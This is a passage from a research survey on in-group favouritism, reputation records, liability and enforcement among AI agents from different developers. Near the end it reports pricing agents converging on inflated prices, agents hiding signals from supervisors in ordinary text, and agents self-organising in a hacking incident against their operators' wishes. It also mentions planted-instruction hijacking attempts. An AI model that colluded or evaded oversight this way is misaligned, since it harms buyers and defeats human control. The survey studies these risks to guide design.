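Chen's stronger evidence comes from invented histories, because these changed the direction of favouritism as well as its size. In the first, each group favoured itself; in the second, everyone split the points evenly; and in the third, the agent's own group favoured the other side. In the fourth, both groups favoured themselves, but the individual insider had been stingy to the agent and the individual outsider had been generous. Giving left the agent with less, and agents could not see the labels when they decided.

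| Model | Groups favour themselves | Even splits | Own group favours outsiders | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
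| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Every model favoured outsiders after watching its own group do so. An agent with built-in loyalty to its group would not do this, and Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders much more than favouritism towards insiders.

In the fourth history, the 11 stronger OpenAI models rewarded the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the stingy insider. The stronger models thus used personal records much as conditional cooperators do. But when Chen displayed the label, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o went back to slightly favouring the stingy insider, by 0.5 and 1.4 points.

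After a history of in-group favouritism, agents on most models also favoured a stranger with their own label over one with the other label. When Chen hid the labels and gave familiar agents new names, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents could change groups but rarely did so on their own, and on eight models no agent accepted a free offer to move. But in scripted continuations where they had moved, agents on 14 of 15 models favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one.

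GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when the history came from actual play, but it showed strong favouritism when given an invented history of favouritism. Actual play began with even splits, so it had nothing else to copy. Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. A population of such agents could therefore look free of bias until it met agents that favoured their own group.

The results for smaller models depend on the wording of the prompt. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose cut the history effect from 3.8 points to −0.1 on GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.5 to 0.6 on GPT-4o. On the nine stronger models that showed the effect, it stayed above 2 points under all four wordings.

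### Reprimands by the offender's own group

Chen also tested how a group's reaction to its own offenders affects the victim. For five rounds, two members of an agent's own group targeted it while the others went along. Afterwards, either the offenders apologised, they returned the points, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. Chen ran six societies for each of the 15 OpenAI models.

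In 14 models, the reprimand did the most to restore the victim's stated identification with its group. Behaviour followed the same order. In GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the group was eventually 2.3 points if nothing happened, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. In the strong models, victims still gave the offenders themselves almost nothing.

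This resembles in-group policing, but the victim was an insider, and the reprimand increased favouritism. It therefore does not show that groups of AI agents would punish their members for wronging outsiders, or that outsiders would benefit if they did.

In another of Chen's tests, agents could give up 1 point to disavow a group member that had cheated. On most models nearly all did, but when the rest of the group excused the cheater, the share that disavowed it fell to 44 percent on GPT-4.1, 42 percent on GPT-4o and 8 percent on o3. Agents that follow their group's leniency so readily would be poor at enforcing a rule that the group does not already support.

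The scandal changed favouritism towards innocent members by less than 1 point in 14 of the 15 models, so agents did not hold one member's offence against the whole group.

### Why labels seem strong in one study and weak in the other

Del Giudice and colleagues found that a label is enough to split a group, while Chen found that a label alone does little when giving requires a sacrifice. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the contrast.

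| | Del Giudice and colleagues | Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of favouritism | Adopting the votes of agents with the same label | Giving more points to insiders |
| Cost of favouring insiders | None to the individual agent | None, or points the agent could have kept |
| When the label could act | Throughout up to 20 or 30 rounds | In a single decision without any history |
| Labels | Family names and colours | Arbitrary group names |
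| Models | Small open-weight models | OpenAI and Claude models |

The difference in stakes explains much of the conflict between these findings. Agents give up nothing by voting with others who share their label, so the fair comparison is with Chen's task in which agents also gave up nothing. Labels had large effects on most models in that task too.

Time probably matters too, because agents in the voting games can see others slightly favouring their own label in early rounds and copy this behaviour in later ones. Chen's test of a bare label excludes this build-up by design. A label with a weak direct effect could therefore still lead to a strong division. Something like this seems to have happened in Chen's societies, where the groups initially differed only in their arbitrary names.

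The largest gap is that the two studies had no model in common. Three of the most recent models that Chen tested, GPT-6 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, ignored a bare label even when giving was free. Del Giudice and colleagues tested no closed models, so it is unknown whether these three would form voting blocs.

Chen's result also may not extend from arbitrary names to origin labels, which could affect how much a model trusts or identifies with another agent. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that such labels had a large and significant effect when Claude Opus 4.8 could either share resources with a coworker or concentrate on its own task. Opus shared in 51 percent of cases when the coworker was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but in only 15 percent when it was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. The coworker's actual model had no significant effect.

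That was one of seven settings in which Cassel and colleagues measured welfare regard, behaviour that appears to take another model's interests into account. Examples include comforting a distressed agent and giving up a place in a queue for computing time. Besides Opus, they tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Opus and Gemini treated models from their own families better than others, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. Averaged over the settings, the gap between own and other families was at most 13 percentage points.

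Opus showed almost no bias in two of the seven settings, and its gap in a third did not recur when Cassel and colleagues repeated the test. They caution that the behaviour need not come from concern for the other model. Opus's explanations did little to clarify its motive, since they mostly did not mention the other agent's identity. It usually cited efficiency when it shared with a supposed Claude model and its own task when it refused other models.

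### Accepting wrong answers from insiders

Favouritism can also affect which information agents believe. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions from nine sets, along with a wrong answer that seven other participants had all given. Without group labels, models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3 percent of cases.

| Source of the wrong answer | Own group | Other group |
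|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colour groups | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Model families | 16.4% (not significant) | 6.9% |
| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% (not significant) |

Ten of the 12 models followed a majority from their own family more often than an unlabelled one, but the average increase was not statistically significant. On average, models followed a majority from another family less often than an unlabelled one, and this decrease was significant. It helped the models avoid errors here only because the majority was always wrong. Soffer and colleagues did not test correct majorities, which models might discount in the same way.

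A single participant with the right answer did not reliably help. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the correct answer from an outsider, models gave the wrong answer even more often, 21.4 percent of the time. Asking models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. With reasoning, the average rates were 8.1 percent for a majority from the model's own group and 5.6 percent for one from another group. Neither differed significantly from the 6.7 percent without labels.

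In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used personas instead of group names. They gave an agent a short description of a person to play, then showed it two different wrong answers, one from an agent with a similar persona and one from an agent with a dissimilar persona. They counted how often agents that had answered correctly on their own switched to each wrong answer. The next table gives the difference between the two rates, in percentage points, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

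| Model | Smallest difference between the two peers | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 35.5 |

The bias generally grew with the gap between the two peers' similarity to the agent. When the gap was small, the bias was often close to zero, and in some of the other question sets it was slightly negative. The bias also distorted the agent's choices when one peer was right and the other wrong. At the largest gap, GPT-4o answered 87 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly when the similar peer was right, but only 58 percent when the dissimilar peer was right.

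Personas also indicate expertise, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the example prompt, a software engineer hears from a data scientist and an artist, and could reasonably trust the data scientist more on a technical question. Lei and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not eliminate it, by using many different personas. They brought the bias close to zero by hiding the peers' personas. They also tested three changes to the prompt that left the personas visible. The simplest change worked best, and it instructed the agent to judge answers by their correctness and ignore any similarity to the peer.

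### Cooperating with agents described as similar

Information about similarity can also lead agents to cooperate when they otherwise would not. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading a score, from 0 to 100 percent, for how similar they were to the other player. The researchers collected ten responses for each decision. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected.

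With a similarity score, six models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, GPT-4o chose erratically, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent, then less as the score rose, and always defected at 100 percent.

Many of the models that cooperated reasoned that a similar player would probably make the same choice. Suppose two agents would otherwise refuse to help each other in a donation game, and one believes that if it helps, the other will also help with probability x. It then expects to gain xb − c, so helping looks worthwhile when x exceeds c/b. The threshold for assortment in the evolutionary models is the same, but helpers in those models actually meet other helpers more often, while the agent here relies on a belief about one partner.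 GPT-5.4 mini tended to reject the argument because its own choice could not influence the other player. Philosophers disagree about who is right.

When Kundu and colleagues had five models from four developers assess each other's answers and reasoning, the models gave high similarity scores throughout. This reduces the risk that cooperation based on similarity becomes another form of favouritism. The researchers also calculated scores from agreement between the models' answers, and these varied more. Using scores from moral dilemmas and a personality test recovered about 72 percent of the gain from mutual cooperation, while using those from a very difficult academic exam recovered almost none.

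The models were poor at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when told in the prompt that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but at 100 percent similarity they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively. A selfish agent that could invent its own score could therefore easily exploit many of these models.

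## Design choices for ecosystems of agents from many developers

When one company's purchasing agent negotiates with another company's sales agent, nobody controls the whole encounter. Developers train and update the models. Operators, the companies and people who deploy agents, write the prompts, grant permissions and often choose their agents' partners. Platforms match agents, keep records and decide what agents can see about each other. Governments decide who is liable when an agent causes harm.

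The setting also affects what each of them can change. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes three settings in a framework written for the Australian government: one organisation may run every agent; several may share an environment under agreed rules, as in a marketplace; or agents may meet on the open internet, where no authority can give everyone an identity or make everyone follow a rule. An operator can hide labels inside its own system without asking anyone, but a shared reputation record requires agreement between organisations, and on the open internet it depends on volunteers.

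### Updates, purchases and copying

Strategies can spread among AI agents even though the agents don't reproduce. Developers release updates that reinforce whatever scored well in training, customers buy the agents that earn them the most, and operators copy prompts and settings that worked for others. Reid and colleagues call the result adaptation pressure. When agents interact repeatedly and their rewards depend on how much value they extract, strategies that extract more become more common, whether or not the people behind the agents approve. For example, an operator whose agents limit their use of a shared resource soon loses out to operators whose agents take more.

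Customers' purchases can favour ethnocentric agents, much as copying does on the standard grid. Suppose a fifth of an agent's encounters are with other developers' agents, and all other agents help every partner. Receiving help gains an agent 3 points (b = 3) and giving it loses 1 (c = 1). An agent that helps all partners then earns 2 points per encounter on average, while one that refuses outsiders earns 2.2. A customer comparing the two sees a 10 percent advantage and has no reason to investigate its source.

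The comparison with evolution has limits, some of them encouraging. A developer can change every copy of a model at once, so a better rule doesn't have to start with a few isolated agents that lose out to their neighbours. A developer can also train for conduct that brings the agents no advantage, because customers or the law require it.

On the other hand, copies of one model tend to behave alike, so an origin label is some evidence of how an agent will behave, as colour is on the grid. An agent therefore has some reason to trust its own model family.

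### The options ranked by evidence

The table ranks six options by how directly evidence from AI agents supports them. The last two are supported only by evolutionary models. Studies of human migration and shared markers are too remote from AI systems to provide much evidence.

| Option | Who can introduce it | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding origin labels from agents | Operators, platforms | Experiments on AI agents with labels shown, hidden and shuffled |
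| Personal records shared across developers | Platforms | Experiments in which AI agents respond to records |
| Neutral enforcement | Platforms, governments | Models, and experiments on people |
| Developer liability | Governments | Models of in-group policing, and the history of merchant communes |
| Matching agents across developers | Platforms, operators | Models alone |
| Roles that cut across origin | Operators | Models alone, with mixed results |

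### Hiding origin labels

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that agents see only what their peers can do, while the orchestrator, the program that assigns the work, keeps each agent's true origin for routing, debugging and accountability. The evidence is strong by the standards of the field, because factions disappeared when the researchers removed the family labels and formed along the new labels when the researchers shuffled them. Hiding the labels also saves money, since groups that saw true family names used 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens per successful run as groups that saw none.

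Removing a label takes care, since it can reach an agent through a system prompt, an agent's name or a message header. Agents might also recognise their own family by its writing style. To test this, Del Giudice and colleagues measured how predictable each agent's messages were to its peers' models. Messages from the same family were slightly more predictable, but in unlabelled groups this made almost no difference to whose votes an agent was inclined to adopt. These were small open-weight models, and more capable ones might learn to use these differences in style or to agree on a hidden signal.

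An agent's origin is sometimes worth knowing, because many agents running on the same model can make the same mistake at the same moment and will share the same security flaws. Reid and colleagues point out that an operator cannot see which models its partners use unless the shared rules require disclosure. Disclosing the model to the platform would meet this need without showing the label to the agents.

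The same arrangement eases the conflict between anonymity and accountability. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes identity binding: verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public. A platform could give each agent a lasting pseudonym, show its record under that name, and reveal its owner only in a dispute. Payment networks already carry related information outside the agents' conversation. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, the merchant, its bank and the buyer's bank can recognise that an agent made the purchase.

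This moves the risk to whoever keeps the file, because a platform that knows every agent's origin can leak that information or use it to favour some agents itself.

### Records that move between platforms

Personal records can help agents from different developers only if the records work on more than one platform. Existing communication protocols don't provide such records. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, standardises how agents use tools. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) covers how agents find each other, exchange messages and keep track of tasks. Neither gives an agent a way to decide whom to trust, as Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the first empirical study of a system that tries to provide one.

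That system is ERC-8004, a proposed standard that went live in January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company runs. An operator adds an agent to one registry and receives a token that identifies the agent and points to a file listing its services. After a job, the client can post a score to a second registry, with two free-form tags describing what the score measures, and other agents can read the scores before hiring. A third registry would hold independent checks of agents' work, but it had not gone live on any of the blockchains studied.

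Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
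| Median cost of forging or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of these agents were registered but did not operate, and most of their reviewers were probably not independent. The standard bars operators from rating their own agents, but they can still do so by opening another account.

Even if clients rated honestly, the scores would be hard to use because they have no common scale. One client may rate uptime and another the share of tasks completed. Language-model agents had the same difficulty when they exchanged ones and zeros without agreeing on what the digits meant. The basic entry also doesn't record whether an agent had good reason to refuse a job, so it is closest to image scoring, under which an agent loses standing even for refusing to help a cheat.

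Unlike in the evolutionary models, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, presumably with the good record attached, and an operator can replace the model behind it at any time. Even an honest update makes earlier ratings weaker evidence about the current agent. A useful record would have to show which version earned each rating, and perhaps give less weight to ratings from before a major change.

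There is better evidence that learning agents respond to reputation when the record is reliable. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) studied programs that learn by trial and error and pass on opinions of one another. Each agent forms an opinion of the agents it can observe, then averages it with the opinions of everyone within a set distance. Opinions stay private when that distance is zero and are shared by the whole population when it is unlimited, much as in an online marketplace's rating system.

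The experiments used two settings, a prisoner's dilemma among randomly drawn groups and a game called Harvest, in which players gather apples that stop growing back if an area is stripped bare. In both, how widely opinions spread affected cooperation. In Harvest, spreading reputations also raised the players' earnings and made them more peaceful. However, each agent's reputation was part of the reward it learned from, so the designers were in effect rewarding agents for having a good reputation. A commercial developer has no such reason to care about its agents' reputations unless good ones bring in business.

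In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) removed that built-in reward and placed one self-interested learner in a population that already followed simple standing or stern judging. Standard training methods failed, producing agents that acted the same way whatever their partner's reputation. A method that traced how each act would change other agents' later decisions reached 99 percent of the full-cooperation benchmark. So a selfish agent can learn to fit in with a good rating system. But the method also trained the learner to rate others to its own advantage, which is a reason to expect strategic ratings as agents improve.

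### Cheap identities and false ratings

An agent with a bad record can drop it by registering again. Suppose newcomers receive help as readily as agents in good standing, and helping takes c = 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient b = 3. Refusing a deserving partner saves 1 point, so an agent gains by cheating and re-registering if a new identity takes less than 1 point to obtain. If other agents catch on only after ten refusals, a new identity must take more than 10 points to obtain to deter cheating.

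A platform could instead require newcomers to give help before they receive any. A newcomer misses out on 3 points of help in each encounter during this probation, so four encounters (12 points) outweigh the 10 points saved by cheating. Honest newcomers lose the same 12 points, though, which protects established developers from new competitors. A refundable deposit is fairer because only cheats lose it, but it still excludes operators that cannot raise the money.

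One operator can also run thousands of identities at once and have them praise each other. Some systems for people prevent this by checking that each account belongs to a different person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for agents, because they have no bodies to check and can be copied with almost no effort. It suggests tying uniqueness to statements from operators, money staked as collateral or a fingerprint of the model, but treats the problem as unsolved. A fingerprint would be an awkward choice here because it could work as an origin label.

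*AgentValve* (2026) limits the damage fake agents can do without trying to limit their number. Each honest agent decides how much to risk on the agents it trusts, and payments can flow only within those limits. If three honest agents have each extended 10 points of credit to a cluster of fakes, the cluster can take at most 30 points, however many members it has. A single public score doesn't cap losses this way. With ERC-8004 ratings, one top rating was enough for the median rated agent to meet a buyer's required score of 90 on every chain.

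Limits also help against agents that are honest until the stakes are high. Reid and colleagues call this last-mile betrayal. If a good record will bring an agent 2 points in each of its next 20 encounters, the record is worth 40 points, and the agent gains by cheating on any deal that lets it take more than that. Partners are safer if they limit what the agent could take in each deal to less than its record is worth.

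Platforms could also accept ratings only from clients that can prove they paid for the job. ERC-8004 allows reviewers to attach such proof, but few do. An operator could still pay itself through a second account, so requiring proof would add only the transaction fee to the cost of a forged rating, unless the platform keeps a share of each payment.

If many institutions run the registry, no single owner can rewrite the scores. Project NANDA at MIT is assembling a registry like this, with signals such as accuracy and incident counts. But the scores come from what agents report about each other, and Reid and colleagues warn that nobody is responsible for their integrity.

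### Developers that answer for their agents

Making developers liable for their agents divides the task of dealing with a rogue agent much as in-group policing does. The victim only has to identify the developer, which has the logs and the model and can find out what went wrong and correct it. Liability also gives the developer a reason to do so, just as it gave medieval communes a reason to discipline the merchants they were liable for.

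Developers are in some ways better placed than those communes. They can correct every copy of a model with one update, and no innocent members suffer the way townspeople suffered for one dishonest merchant.

The most direct proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. As of 4 December 2026, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. The sponsors' 19 November announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promotes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but does not mention liability.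 The liability clause may well change before any vote.

Other proposals partly overlap with this one. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Nicholas Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means that victims need not prove negligence. In such cases, developers also could not use the defence that a model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

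Europe's proposed AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with agents. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents.

Liability deters misconduct only if the responsible developer is held liable often enough. Suppose an agent's misconduct makes an outsider lose 3 points, and the developer could have prevented it by giving up 1 point. If the developer has to compensate the victim for the full loss, prevention is worthwhile when more than a third of victims win compensation. If half of victims can trace the developer and half of those win, only a quarter are compensated, and damages would have to exceed 4 points to make prevention worthwhile. Identity binding helps by making developers easier to trace.

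It is also often unclear who is to blame for the misconduct. A developer cannot foresee every operator's prompt, and anyone can modify an open-weight model after its release. If the law holds only developers responsible, operators have less reason to be careful.

Liability has two further limits as a remedy for favouritism. First, courts compensate people for harm, and an agent that only gives its own family better terms has usually harmed nobody in the legal sense. Liability can therefore discourage attacks on outsiders without discouraging refusals to help them. Second, it may make favouritism worse. If a deal with another developer's agent brings 2 points but an expected 2.5 points in damages, the developer's safest course is to have its agents deal only with each other.

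### Neutral enforcement, and platforms with agents of their own

Platforms can penalise conduct that no court would consider. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations that share an environment should agree on standards of conduct, name arbitrators and allow time to cancel high-value deals. The platform's software can automatically impose quotas or halt trading when agents overuse a shared resource.

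There is a better case for enforcing such limits than for trusting agents to restrain themselves. In GovSim, a set of simulations that Reid and colleagues cite, language models shared renewable fisheries and pastures. With neutral instructions, they used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. This shows a need for enforcement, but not that any particular scheme would work or would treat agents of every origin alike.

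Speed is another difficulty, because agents can complete many deals in the time a human arbitrator takes to read one complaint. An operator alone also cannot reverse a transfer to another organisation. Automatic penalties would keep up with the agents, but they need accurate records. Penalties based on conflicting records can leave everyone worse off than no penalties, as happened in the earlier example where four groups each kept their own records.

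A platform that also sells agents has a reason to favour them. It might rank them first, excuse their offences or adopt an identity standard that rivals find hard to meet. The last risk is plausible, since Reid and colleagues report concern that identity systems could lock operators into one vendor.

Researchers use label swapping to detect bias in agents, and the same method could detect bias in platforms. An auditor would submit the same request or complaint many times, changing only the stated origin, and compare the results. About 30 trials with each label would usually be enough to reveal a gap as large as the one Cassel and colleagues found when they swapped the labels of Claude Opus 4.8's coworkers.

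Someone other than the platform has to run the audit. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and two rival bills would rely on independent organisations. All three address dangerous models, so a platform could pass all their tests and still favour its own agents.

### Matching across developers and mixing teams

A platform that assigns partners without regard to origin controls the mixing rate. If developers supply shares s₁, s₂ and so on of a large population, the share of encounters between different developers' agents is

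1 − (s₁² + s₂² + …).

If three developers supply 50, 30 and 20 percent of the agents, 62 percent of encounters are between agents from different developers. That falls to 18 percent if two developers supply 90 and 10 percent, and an agent from the dominant developer then meets an outsider in only one encounter out of ten. If only the smaller developer's agents penalised refusals, a good reputation with them would be worth 0.3 points per encounter (a tenth of b = 3), less than the 1 point an agent gives up by helping. Blind matching therefore does little to restrain a dominant developer unless all agents share one record.

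No experiment on AI agents has isolated the effect of matching. In the evolutionary models, more contact led to cooperation only where agents could remember or look up how individual agents had behaved. Otherwise it often led to selfishness, so platforms should not expect much from matching alone. Matching also requires that agents can work together, and Reid and colleagues warn that vendors may adopt different standards or implement the same one differently.

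Mixed teams are a closer form of contact, but putting several model families in one team did not prevent factions in Del Giudice and colleagues' study, where every group was mixed. When agents saw true labels, teams with equal numbers from each family divided slightly more sharply than unbalanced teams in all six comparisons of game and team size, even though no family had a majority.

Those agents had no distinct roles, so roles such as planner and reviewer might still help if each included agents from every family. But arbitrary colours were enough to produce factions, so teams might divide by role instead of by family. In the model by Hales and Edmonds, agents likewise stopped discriminating by ethnicity mainly because they had begun to discriminate by culture. An easy test would be to run the same voting games with roles that cut across families and check whether agents vote by role or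 by family.

Until someone does, the better reason to mix model families is that a reviewer built on a different model is less likely to repeat the original agent's mistakes. That benefit doesn't require agents to know each other's origin.

### Impartial agents can still refuse

All these options are meant to make agents impartial, which means applying the same test to every partner, whatever its origin. An impartial agent can refuse a partner with a bad record, limit what it risks on a stranger and turn down a harmful request. An agent that helps unconditionally, like the universal cooperators in the models, applies no test.

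Trusting every agent would be dangerous in practice. Reid and colleagues cite research in which adding one persuasive adversarial agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to hijack agents through instructions planted in posts. Reid and colleagues advise operators on the open internet to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile.

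That advice is hard to reconcile with strategies like tit-for-tat, which begin by helping. Limiting the size of first deals is a workable compromise, as long as the limit is the same for all strangers, whatever their origin. An operator that waives the limit for agents of its own model family reintroduces favouritism in the name of security, and gives attackers a reason to forge that family's label.

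### When agents cooperate at people's expense

The most serious objection to encouraging cooperation between AI agents is that it may harm people outside the arrangement. Price collusion is the standard example. Suppose two shops sell a product that costs them 5 points per unit. Competing at a price of 6, they sell 100 units and earn 100 points in total. If their pricing agents both charge 8 and sales fall to 80, the shops earn 240 points. Assuming demand falls steadily as the price rises, buyers lose 180 points, which is 40 more than the 140 the shops gain.

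When two selling agents both keep their prices inflated, either could win nearly all the sales by charging slightly less. Keeping prices high is therefore a kind of cooperation in which each seller gives up sales to help the other, and the public benefits when an agent refuses to cooperate. Reid and colleagues report that agents based on language models have converged on inflated prices in simulations without being instructed to.

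The mechanisms that protect outsiders from favouritism can also protect a cartel. Punishment can enforce almost any rule, including a rule against cutting prices. Sellers' agents could give bad ratings to any agent that cuts its price, and a shared record would carry those ratings to every platform. Favouritism might help buyers, because a cartel limited to one developer's agents faces competition from other developers' agents. In such a market, universal cooperation between agents would be worse for people than cooperation only between agents from the same developer.

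Collusion may not require communication. Many of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated with similar players because they expected those players to make the same choice. Two pricing agents that knew they ran on the same model could reach a high price by the same reasoning, though the study did not test this. Hiding origin labels would remove that cue, which is another reason to hide them.

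Supervisors who only read agents' messages would miss this kind of collusion. Reid and colleagues add that agents could also hide signals in ordinary text. Regulators would have to look at the prices, or test rival sellers' agents together in a simulated market before release.

Developer liability works less well against collusion than against attacks on outsiders, because the company that deploys a colluding agent gains from it. In the example, each shop earns an extra 70 points. If regulators detect one case in five, the penalty must exceed 350 points per shop to make collusion unprofitable. The loss is also spread over many buyers, few of whom would find it worth suing.

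Agents can also cooperate against the wishes of those who run them. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 independently launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles and tasks that nobody had designed. By the usual measures, this cooperation succeeded, since agents with no earlier ties divided up the work and helped each other.

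Designers therefore have to consider whose interests help between agents serves, and not just aim for more of it. Agents that share a task should help each other whoever developed them, but agents that sell competing products should not help each other set prices. This affects which records platforms can safely publish. Buyers' agents need detailed records to find honest sellers, but if those records show each seller's past prices, sellers' agents can use them to identify and punish whoever undercuts the rest.
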